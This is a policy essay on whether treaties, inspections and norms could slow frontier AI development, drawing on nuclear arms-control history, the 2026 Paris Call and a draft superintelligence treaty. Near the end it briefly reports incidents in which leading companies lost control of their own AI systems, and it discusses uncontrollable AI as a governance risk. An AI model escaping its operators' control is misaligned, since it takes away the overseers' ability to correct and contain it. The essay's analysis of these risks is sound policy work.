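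Negotiators can write a treaty so that it takes effect only after particular states have ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states. This protects each of them from being bound while others are not, but it also lets any one of them block the treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is an early test. It came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and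 the United Kingdom, presumably because the declaration stayed open to new endorsements. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

The signatories promised very little. The firmest commitment is that developers will be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. Developers will also disclose known risks, but they will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". Everyone will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which companies must do anyway where those standards are law. The signatories see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help with serious incidents. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI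 safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results and the Canadian text omits the word, but the difference hardly matters because neither version provides for inspectors.

The fact that neither leader signed the Call is only weak evidence that such agreements attract states that were not going to race, because about 180 other states didn't sign either. If nine of the 193 states had signed at random, there would have been a 91 percent chance that neither leader was among them.

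Bessent's presence is better evidence, because it means Washington could easily have signed. The burden of compliance can hardly have deterred it. It more likely declined because the Trump administration dislikes international AI rules in general, or because it feared that a harmless declaration would become the basis for a more demanding one. States may therefore stay out of a shallow agreement because they expect its terms to become more demanding. Verdier's model leaves this out because it treats the terms as fixed.

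If any companies are racing, OpenAI and Anthropic are, yet both signed. We should expect this from a shallow agreement, because even the most ambitious developer can join one without changing its plans. Their signatures would mean much more if they had promised to delay a model.

An earlier declaration made stronger demands and drew more governments. In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. The initial signatories included Germany, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but again not the United States or China. The signatories were mostly asking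 for restrictions on companies based elsewhere, so their support doesn't show how they would respond to restrictions on themselves.

### A hundred states

As with the smoking pledge, an AI treaty's compliance rate would not show how many members the treaty had changed the behavior of, or which ones, and which ones can matter more. Suppose that of 100 states, 90 would never race and ten would. The 90 join a treaty, and so do two of the ten, which stop racing because of it. The other eight stay out and keep racing.

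No member is racing and every non-member is, although the treaty changed only two states. The contrast would be just as sharp if it had changed none of the ten, or nine:

| Racers the treaty changed | Members | Members racing | Non-members | Non-members racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0% | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 92 | 0% | 8 | 100% |
| 9 | 99 | 0% | 1 | 100% |

How much good the treaty did also depends on which two states it stopped from racing. Suppose the ten racers are two leaders and eight followers. Over some period, each leader has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and each follower a 1 percent chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster with all ten racing is 1 − 0.8² × 0.99⁸, or about 41 percent. With 92 members and perfect compliance in either case, a treaty that stops two followers reduces that chance to 40 percent, while one that stops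 both leaders reduces it to 8 percent.

The risks would not really be independent. If the leaders stopped, the followers might slow down because they had nobody to chase or copy, or speed up because they could now take the lead. If only one leader stopped, the other might slow down too or try to get further ahead. The benefit of changing any two states' behavior therefore depends on how the other eight respond.

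Verdier's model suggests that a treaty will tend to restrain the wrong two states. Negotiators who value every state's restraint equally will start with the states that are easiest to persuade, which will usually be followers. Valuing restraint equally was a tolerable simplification in nuclear diplomacy. In the example, however, stopping the two leaders lowers the risk by 33 percentage points, while stopping two followers lowers it by one. Negotiators should be willing to concede far more for a leader's signature, and they should not mind much if fewer states sign as a result.

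### What the other ninety can contribute

The example leaves out some ways a treaty could help even if most members never meant to race. Other governments can learn something about a state's intentions from its membership, though they learn little from a single popular treaty because nearly every state has joined. Kaplow, in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, argues that they can learn much more from several overlapping agreements. If three states would accept at most light, moderate and strict inspections respectively, all three will sign a weak agreement, two will sign a moderate one, and only one will sign the strictest.

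Nuclear safeguards work somewhat like this. NPT members can be in any of seven positions, from no safeguards agreement to comprehensive safeguards plus the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Members are supposed to bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months but have taken nearly ten years on average.

Kaplow scored each state's support for non-proliferation by its membership in 22 nuclear agreements, then studied how other governments treated states with weapons programmes between 1957 and 2001. Among pairs of states where punishment was a realistic possibility, a state scoring one standard deviation above the average was about 9 percentage points less likely to face threatened or actual sanctions than a state scoring one below it. The other government was also about 10 percentage points less likely to consider or carry out a military attack. Membership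 in the NPT itself was associated with more sanctions, which fits the view that violating a treaty has worse consequences than never having joined.

The score is an imperfect measure of what governments want. It ranked the United States 111th in 2010, although few governments have worked harder to stop others from getting the bomb. It seems to measure willingness to accept obligations as much as opposition to proliferation. Still, adding the score to a statistical model improved its predictions of sanctions, while adding NPT membership worsened them.

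An AI treaty could imitate this arrangement. A basic agreement might cover incident reports, with optional protocols on outside testing, inspections of data centres and limits on training. Governments could then learn about each state's intentions from which protocols it accepted. But joining has to place some burden on a state. Kaplow's results also suggest that a state that meant to race could join undemanding agreements in the hope of lenient treatment later. Declarations like the Paris Call require so little that they could serve this purpose.

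Some states that join a treaty willingly may also come to regret it. By Kaplow's count, 18 states besides the five recognised nuclear powers have sought nuclear weapons since 1940, and nine of them did so while they were NPT members. Bressler counts only five cheats, a difference that reflects disagreement over what counts as a weapons programme. On either count, some members had not given up nuclear weapons for good.

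The same could happen in AI, perhaps faster. A state that cannot race today may be able to within a few years, and persuading it to renounce racing will be easier before it has companies, investors and generals who would object. As with the NPT, a later government could not withdraw without the other states knowing.

States that would not race themselves can also deny racers a place to work. If one country restricts large training runs, a company may move them to another, much as shipowners register their vessels where the rules are loosest. A state that would never race might still host someone else's data centre for the jobs and tax revenue. A treaty that makes it refuse has constrained it, although a count of racing governments would not show this.

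The benefit depends on closing nearly all the suitable havens, since one may be enough for a determined company. The number of suitable places is limited, however, because a very large data centre needs a lot of electricity and a steady supply of chips. Closing havens would not restrict the leaders' data centres at home.

Wide membership also makes the remaining holdouts conspicuous. Intelligence agencies can watch eight countries more closely than a hundred, and a government that refuses to sign what nearly everyone else has signed will have to explain why. In AI, this would mainly help identify newcomers, since American and Chinese companies are already known to be racing.

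### Telling constraint from screening

If governments conclude an AI treaty, the best evidence of whether it constrains its members will come from plans that existed before negotiations began. Researchers could record chip orders, power contracts, budgets and announced training runs, and see whether states that joined cut back more than non-members with similar plans. They would have to start early, because a government that expects a treaty has a reason to exaggerate its plans so that it can offer to give up the excess.

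Accidental delays in joining could also help. Suppose two countries with similar AI industries decide to join, but a court case or an early election delays one by two years. If only the country already bound by the treaty slows down during those years, the decision to join can't explain the difference, because both countries had made that decision. This comparison would be a rough substitute for the lottery that Bressler imagined for the NPT.

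An AI treaty may provide a kind of evidence of restraint that the nuclear treaty can't. It might limit the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train one model. If members' largest models clustered just below the limit while those of non-members did not, the limit would be affecting what members built, or at least what they reported. Inspectors would also have to rule out that developers were splitting one training run into several to stay under the limit. If every member's largest model used a hundredth of the permitted amount, the limit would not be restraining anyone.

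The treaty's effect will be easier to judge when a capable member has a strong reason to race, such as a rival's breakthrough or a nationalist election victory at home. If that member held back, its internal papers might show whether officials had cited the treaty as a reason. A treaty that constrains its members should also lead to requests for exemptions, quarrels over inspections, demands for compensation and occasional violations. If members that could have raced went ten years without any of these, screening would be the better explanation for their compliance.

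## Does the evidence carry over to limits on the leading states?

Most of the evidence does not carry over, because a limit on frontier AI would bind the leading states first, while the NPT's good record comes from states that joined without nuclear weapons. The treaty set no ceiling for the states that already had them, and the world's stockpile grew from about 38,000 warheads in 1970 to a peak in the 1980s.

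The leading states would also take a risk that most NPT members did not. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, note that small states can give up a weapon because great powers offer them more security than the weapon would. Nobody can offer the United States or China that kind of security. Better evidence comes from the failed 1946 attempt to control nuclear technology, and from the later treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own forces.

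### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs. That March, a group of American officials and consultants under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that no system relying on inspection could make anyone secure. If states could mine uranium and run reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each activity, and national rivalries would turn every judgement into a dispute. The group proposed that an international body control all the dangerous activities, starting with uranium and thorium mining. Inspectors would then not need to judge intentions, because any mine outside the body's control would be a violation.

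Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before controls were settled, and refused to give up its veto. By the end of the year the plan had little chance, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

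Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The American sequence would have opened the Soviet Union to inspection while the United States still had the bomb. The United States, under the Soviet sequence, would have lost its lead before anyone could check for secret Soviet work. President Harry Truman also insisted that the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer argued that they soon would. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this as an example of a leader too attached to an advantage to accept that it was temporary.

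They still think that governments should reconsider an international monopoly for AI. It would need less intrusive inspection than a limit on national projects, since nobody would have to work out which large training runs were acceptable. If AI has strong economies of scale, a joint project might also get so far ahead that outsiders would not try to compete. But a state that captured the organisation would gain enormous power, and the problem of who gives up what first would be the same as in 1946.

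### What Washington and Moscow agreed to limit

The two superpowers had more success with narrower agreements. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led in 1972 to a freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The freeze did not cover warheads, so both governments put several on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing within the limits. A second SALT agreement, signed in 1979, never entered into force.

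Deep cuts came only as the Cold War ended. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, counted under the treaty's own rules, and New START, signed in 2010, reduced the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. In 2021 the Biden administration and Russia extended New START for five years without conditions. Some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on the weapons the treaty left out, according to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, a paper from the American defence think tank CSBA. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

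As with the NPT, whether this record counts as a success depends on what would have happened without the agreements. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, argues that they probably kept the arms race from getting worse. The sceptics at NIPP (2026), another American think tank, reply that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Both could be right, since an agreement can slow an arms race for a time and still place tighter limits on the more scrupulous side.

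The superpowers also had reasons to negotiate besides restraint. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that the Nixon administration sought advantage as well as stability from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that both superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. This suggests that Washington and Beijing might find it easier to agree on keeping other countries behind than on slowing themselves down.

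Emery-Xu and colleagues go further and find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The major powers banned biological weapons in 1972, but nuclear weapons already served the same purpose better, and even so the Soviet Union cheated. They banned nuclear weapons in space when few people thought they would be useful there. The limits on missile defence covered systems that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once better ones began to look feasible.

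The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fits this claim least well. Battleships were the most powerful warships of their day, and the naval powers scrapped dozens of large ships to comply. The limits slowed naval competition for more than a decade, until Germany and Japan abandoned them. But the treaty capped the number and size of a mature weapon. It is good evidence that leading states sometimes accept real cuts, but much weaker evidence that they would stop developing a technology that was still improving quickly.

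START had another advantage that an AI agreement may lack. Once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, an extra warhead was worth little, so both could give some up with little loss of security. Nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar point, where further advances add little. If each new model brings a large military or economic gain, the temptation to build the next one will not fade as the temptation to build more warheads did.

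### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals that want to limit their weapons also have to check on each other. Weisiger (2024) writes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that it is hard to prove compliance without becoming more vulnerable to espionage. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this difficulty explains many arms control failures.

They argue that rivals often fail to reach agreements because the access needed to catch a cheat would also help the inspecting state win a war or an arms race. Rivals have a reason to agree, since an arms race wastes money and an agreement could give them the same balance of power at lower cost. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because inspectors with enough access could catch any cheating.

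In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, *τ* the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and *k* the cost of the effort. *G* is what success would be worth compared with being punished, and *S* is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the state complies if

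[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. Success is worth more when the weapon is more decisive, so inspectors then need a better chance of detecting an effort. Suppose *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. The chance of detection must be at least 44 percent if success is worth 60, and at least 78 percent if it is worth 90.

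Too much access can also undermine an agreement. Suppose that inspections that detect more than 60 percent of efforts to arm would reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. A deal is then possible for the less valuable weapon, with a detection rate between 44 and 60 percent, but no level of inspection satisfies both sides for the more valuable one. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both states can arm.

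Iraq is their most striking case. After the Gulf War it obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office in charge of hiding those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while it was trying to overthrow him. American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

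The problem can also determine which weapons an agreement covers. Between the world wars, spies and newspaper reports could reveal whether a country was building a battleship, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Air forces were harder to limit because a factory could switch from civilian to military aircraft. France wanted inspections, but Britain feared that they would expose its shortage of supplies, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

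Satellites later monitored missile silos as spies had monitored battleships, which made the 1972 freeze possible. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered smaller, mobile missiles that satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Under the eventual compromise, inspectors watched a missile plant with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

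These cases make the theory plausible but don't establish how often it applies. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this problem didn't necessarily cause all of that spending. The reasoning could also be circular. Soviet leaders decided in the 1980s that inspections were less risky than their generals said, and they may have reached that view partly because they already wanted a treaty. If so, political will can make the problem look smaller, as well as increase when the problem looks smaller.

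### What inspectors would see in an AI laboratory

Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be hardest when the banned activity is small, fast, similar to civilian work and close to other secrets. Frontier AI has most of these features. A large data centre is easy to see, but, as with an interwar aircraft factory, outsiders can't tell what it is being used for. It could be serving customers or training a prohibited model.

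How much inspectors would have to learn depends on what the agreement restricts. Counting chips and measuring electricity would reveal a country's computing capacity but few of its methods. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might need records of how the chips were used. To enforce a ban on certain kinds of research, they would have to understand the research and could then take the ideas home, a risk that does not arise when nuclear inspectors count fuel rods.

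Inspectors could also learn how to attack a data centre. They might find out which of its customers were military, where it was vulnerable, or how someone could corrupt a training run without the operators noticing. The problem is more severe for cyber weapons, which are useful only while they are secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues remark that a digital arsenal, unlike a stock of explosives, can be ruined by listing what is in it.

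Coe and Vaynman suggest that states could use a neutral inspector, improve remote monitoring, or rely on the openness of the society being monitored. A neutral inspector could limit its reports to whether a company had complied, but both governments would have to trust it not to leak, and Iraq's experience gives them a reason not to. Better sensors would help more with counting data centres than with identifying what runs in them. Openness would make the United States easier to monitor than China, so an equal exchange of inspectors could look attractive to Washington but damaging to Beijing.

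### NPT+: few holders and rules of use

The simplest response is not to inspect the leading states closely. The "NPT+" proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues would let a small club of states develop the most advanced AI under agreed rules of use. The club would share benefits with other states, and these might include access to advanced models over the internet without possession of them.

The club could keep others out in several ways. One state can restrict exports by itself, as the United States has done with advanced chips. A group can coordinate export policies without a treaty, as 42 states do for weapons and related technology under the Wassenaar Arrangement. A treaty could add inspections of states outside the club. Club members might disclose only their military doctrines to one another, since each could track a few rivals by ordinary espionage.

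Great powers would find NPT+ easier to accept than a cap because it would preserve their advantage. A violation would also usually matter less to them, since the tenth state to get a weapon changes the balance of power less than the first. Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ is the only multilateral approach to powerful military technology with a strong historical precedent.

Members would still have to work constantly to maintain it. Excluded states would resent the cost, companies would want to sell to them, and members would be tempted to make exceptions for friendly states. The Western controls on exports to the communist bloc were replaced by the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement after the Cold War, when the threat that had justified them receded.

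The larger objection is that NPT+ would leave the leading states free to race each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ could be enough if developers learn to make some class of powerful systems safe and then gain little by building riskier ones. If the reward for taking risks stays high, NPT+ only reduces the number of states taking them. It is therefore a reasonable response to the danger that many states or terrorists will get hold of advanced AI, but a poor one to the danger that a leading laboratory will build something it can't control.

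### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty for that second danger in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute has long warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, could cause human extinction. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models.

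The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others, and each could veto the Council's decisions. A technical body would run the system from day to day. In an emergency, its director could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The main limits concern the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

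| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance, and the technical body may monitor it |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical or self-driving systems |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |

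The ban would affect the leaders immediately. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

To enforce the limits, each member would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under optimistic assumptions, they could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Clusters small enough to be exempt from registration would therefore be too slow to be useful for banned training. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell any to states outside the agreement.

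The agreement would also restrict research that could make the limits obsolete, including research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient chips. Each government would enforce these rules at home. To check on one another, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

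The secrecy problem is worst for these research rules, and the draft only partly addresses it. At sensitive sites, such as military data centres, the draft allows more automated checks and less foreign access. This protects secrets but weakens inspection where a government could most easily hide a banned project.

Members could also ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each could also block a Council finding that it had broken the agreement. Baruch tried to remove the veto, and the Soviet Union refused. Scher and colleagues keep the veto, which makes their draft easier to sign but harder to enforce against the two members that matter most.

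The draft relies instead on each government's own intelligence and willingness to act. A state with credible evidence of a dangerous project could take "protective actions" after trying milder measures such as sanctions, or sooner in an emergency. These actions could include cyberattacks, seizing chips, or military strikes on data centres, even in a country that never joined. The Council would review each action afterwards, and other members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate one. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on its own territory.

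A member leaving the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. This would close the loophole that North Korea used. A great power that had decided to race could still refuse to give up its chips, leaving the other members with only sanctions or force.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggest working towards the treaty in stages, beginning with hotlines, limited disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles the first of these stages. But governments can take these early steps without intending to take the later ones.

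### Foreign auditors inside the companies

A common reason given for delay is that the technology for checking AI chips without exposing secrets is not ready. Choussat and Khoja argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that governments do not need it. Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese auditors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything.

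Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes, and AI systems could help auditors search them. Choussat and Khoja think an unapproved training run would then be extremely hard to hide. Auditors could also enforce finer rules than a cap on training by checking, for instance, how long AI agents work on AI research without supervision, or which abilities a company is trying to improve in an existing model.

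Choussat and Khoja respond to the objection that this would give away trade secrets by arguing that states can already steal them. Employees change jobs and talk, governments can bribe or threaten insiders, and hackers can get in through software or equipment. Choussat and Khoja would look for hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' sales records with the computing power that companies declare, then checking satellite images and electricity use.

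The reply about secrets is the right kind of argument, because inspection harms a country only to the extent that it reveals something new. But stolen information is often incomplete or out of date, and a thief can't always tell whether it is genuine. An auditor with access to everything would have the current version and could ask the people who wrote it what it meant. Equal access would also harm one country more than the other if one steals more successfully.

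Inspections also create a security risk. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if either country refused inspections, its rival could slow it down by sabotaging its training runs. The auditors' access would be very useful for planning that sabotage. Saddam feared the inspectors for this reason, and a government that expected the agreement to collapse would have good reason to fear them too.

The Cold War inspections that they cite are not a close precedent either. American and Soviet inspectors counted weapons under rules negotiated to keep them from learning the designs, whereas whole-lab inspection would show auditors the designs of AI systems. The United States retreated from its own proposal for unrestricted missile inspections, which suggests it might also back away from letting Chinese officials read the internal messages of OpenAI or Anthropic.

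Auditors in known companies would also miss a government project elsewhere. Chip sales records would help reveal one, but Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring new chips is not enough, because a country could use chips it already has. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, which could be large even if they are a small share of the total.

Choussat and Khoja are probably right that human auditors could detect most violations at the companies they inspected. Coe and Vaynman would agree, since in their theory enough access can always expose cheating. They disagree about whether a lack of political will is separate from the inspection problem. Governments may lack the will partly because they know what the auditors would see. If auditors came from third countries, examined only large computing jobs, and reported only whether those jobs were allowed, they would catch fewer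 violations, but governments would be more likely to accept the inspections.

### Must the rivals be equals first?

The case for negotiating limits at parity is that a country with a large lead would want a great deal in return for giving it up. Emery-Xu and colleagues think limits on AI will be easiest to agree on before one country pulls far ahead, while neither side knows who would win the race and both might want insurance against losing. The 1972 missile freeze fits this view, because the Soviet Union had by then caught up in long-range missiles.

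In other cases, states agreed to limits before their forces were equal. The naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan only three-fifths of the battleship tonnage it allowed Britain or the United States. In 1963, when the American nuclear arsenal was still several times larger than the Soviet one, the two governments agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. According to *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a history from the American Foreign Service Association, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had deeply shaken both leaders and first moved them to pursue serious arms control. Both could see that either country could destroy the other's cities, even though their arsenals were unequal.

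Mutual vulnerability therefore seems more important than equality. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage already makes AI rivals vulnerable to each other. A RAND researcher replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. If that is right, a leading state may think it can win safely and so have less reason to accept limits.

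Apart from the risk of sabotage, the United States and China are both vulnerable, whoever is ahead, if an uncontrollable AI system built in one country would endanger people everywhere. This could support an agreement between unequal rivals, but only if both governments believe in the danger. They may need to be persuaded of it, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev already knew that hydrogen bombs worked.

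Parity can also make a failed agreement more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a cap could keep several competitors close together, all on the verge of an important advance. If the cap broke down, each would have a strong reason to rush. If one country were far ahead instead, the others might give up and the leader might feel able to take more care.

The details of a limit also determine which country it disadvantages. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A cap above the level of both countries' current models would give China time to close the gap. The cap they propose is below that level, and they acknowledge that it would cede the American lead. But both countries could keep using their existing models, so the United States would have the better ones for a while. Each government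 could therefore find a reason to call the cap unfair.

Bessent's and Trump's remarks at the time of the Shenzhen meeting suggested that in autumn 2026 Washington expected to stay ahead. Xi called for cooperation on safety, as we might expect from the country that was behind, but did not publicly offer to limit Chinese training or admit American inspectors. The companies had moved further. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, after months of cybersecurity scares and incidents in which they had lost control of their own systems.

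## Could norms restrain AI development?

Norms could restrain some uses of AI, but they probably could not slow the leading developers unless each could check what the others were doing. A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behavior, and breaking one may bring shame or exclusion even where no law applies. Many scholars attribute much of nuclear restraint to a norm. If they are right, AI rivals might restrain themselves with less of the intrusive inspection they find hard to accept.

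### How a norm could stop a weapons programme

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and scholars use the term "nuclear taboo" for the strong expectation that none will. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, traces this norm to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. As details of the suffering became public, he writes, many leaders recoiled from the prospect of nuclear war and looked for other ways to protect their countries.

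The taboo against using nuclear weapons also makes them less worth owning. A government gets less for its money from a weapon it can hardly ever use, and it has less need of one if it trusts its neighbours not to use theirs. But this effect is limited, because the nine nuclear states think the threat of using their weapons deters attack, however reluctant they would be to carry it out, and so they keep them.

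The NPT turned this reluctance into a public commitment. As membership grew from 46 countries to 91 in 1975 and eventually to 191, building a bomb became something only outcasts did. In the 1950s, Sweden, Canada and Australia were among the first countries to consider or pursue nuclear weapons, but a government that did so now would be grouped with North Korea.

Regional treaties strengthened the commitment by creating nuclear-weapon-free zones, whose members promise not to make, acquire, test or possess nuclear weapons. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the first of these treaties, the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, with Cuba signing last in 1995. Four more zones cover Africa, Central Asia, Southeast Asia and the South Pacific. Robichaud thinks the zones helped neighbours reassure each other and so avoid arms races that none of them wanted.

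Finally, a norm can affect domestic politics. It can strengthen officials who oppose a weapons programme, as Potter's project found in Japan and South Korea, and campaigners can use it to embarrass ministers whose policies contradict their promises.

The best statistical evidence on regional pressure concerns a newer agreement, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright and took effect in 2021. *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* divides states into 14 regional groups and measures how many of each state's partners had signed or joined before the treaty took effect. For example, nine of Jamaica's 12 partners in the Caribbean Community had signed. States with more signers in their group were significantly more likely to commit.

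But the pressure worked only on states that had already made other non-proliferation commitments and did not think the ban would weaken their security. It did not work on the 44 states that have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend the negotiations, because its parliament made the government go, and it then cast the only vote against the treaty. Even where the pressure seemed to work, neighbours may have made the same choice because they faced the same circumstances.

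### Did capable states hold back because of a norm?

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was able to. This was roughly true at the time, but Robichaud's main argument is that it soon stopped being true. Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa showed that a determined country of modest means could build a bomb, so many richer countries could have done so too. About two dozen countries still keep some of the necessary capability as a hedge. The great majority of states weighed the pros and cons, decided against the bomb, and stuck to that decision.

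Nuclear weapons spread much less after 1974 than experts expected. India tested a nuclear device that year, and the CIA then listed ten more countries that might follow. Only three countries have acquired nuclear weapons since, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its six. Robichaud partly credits alliances, export controls, and the threat of sanctions or force, but suspects the norm mattered more than any of these.

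Robichaud argues persuasively that politics stopped more countries from getting nuclear weapons than technology did. It is much less clear that the norm against getting them was the political reason, because a norm's effect is as hard to separate from what states already wanted as a treaty's is. Robichaud also observes that nuclear weapons have little military or political value for most NPT members. The norm may have reduced that value, or it may be popular because most states never had much use for the bomb.

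The behavior of states that did build the bomb is good evidence that the norm exists. Israel has never admitted having nuclear weapons, and India described its 1974 test as a peaceful explosion. Governments usually hide or relabel what they expect others to condemn. But both countries still built the bomb, and secrecy also helps a government avoid sanctions.

### Ukraine, Japan and Egypt

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, four of the new states had about 29,000 Soviet nuclear weapons between them. Ukraine hosted the third-largest arsenal in the world, and by 1996 it had sent all its warheads to Russia. Budjeryn (2022), a historian of Ukraine's disarmament, argues that the non-proliferation norm contributed more to this outcome than people realise.

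Ukraine had promised to become non-nuclear, but it also claimed to own the weapons as a successor to the Soviet Union. The NPT has no category for a temporary owner, and Ukraine could not join as a nuclear-weapon state. According to *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*, The Strategy Bridge's review of Budjeryn's book, the treaty's categories were the main obstacle to Ukraine's claim. The United States and Russia could also argue that the treaty's survival was at stake, because its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. Ukraine's leaders wanted to join the international community as good citizens, and the norm required them to give up the weapons first.

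Ukraine's decision to disarm has several rival explanations. Ukraine first promised to be non-nuclear in July 1990, while it was still part of the Soviet Union. Arms Control Today's *Ukraine's Nuclear Predicament and the Nonproliferation Regime* quotes a Ukrainian diplomat who thought a nuclear Ukraine could not be fully independent, since the weapons would tie it to Moscow. The Chernobyl accident had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Ukraine also badly needed money, and Washington and Moscow were pressing it to disarm.

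Potter's earlier research gave the NPT only a secondary role in Ukraine's disarmament. But in a review of Budjeryn's article, Potter (2022) calls the finding that the treaty and its norm were critical perhaps the article's most important conclusion. The norm probably did have some independent effect, by making it harder for Ukraine to spend a few years bargaining as a nuclear state. But outside powers enforced the norm on a country that needed their help. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a norm would affect the United States or China, which don't need outside help in the same way.

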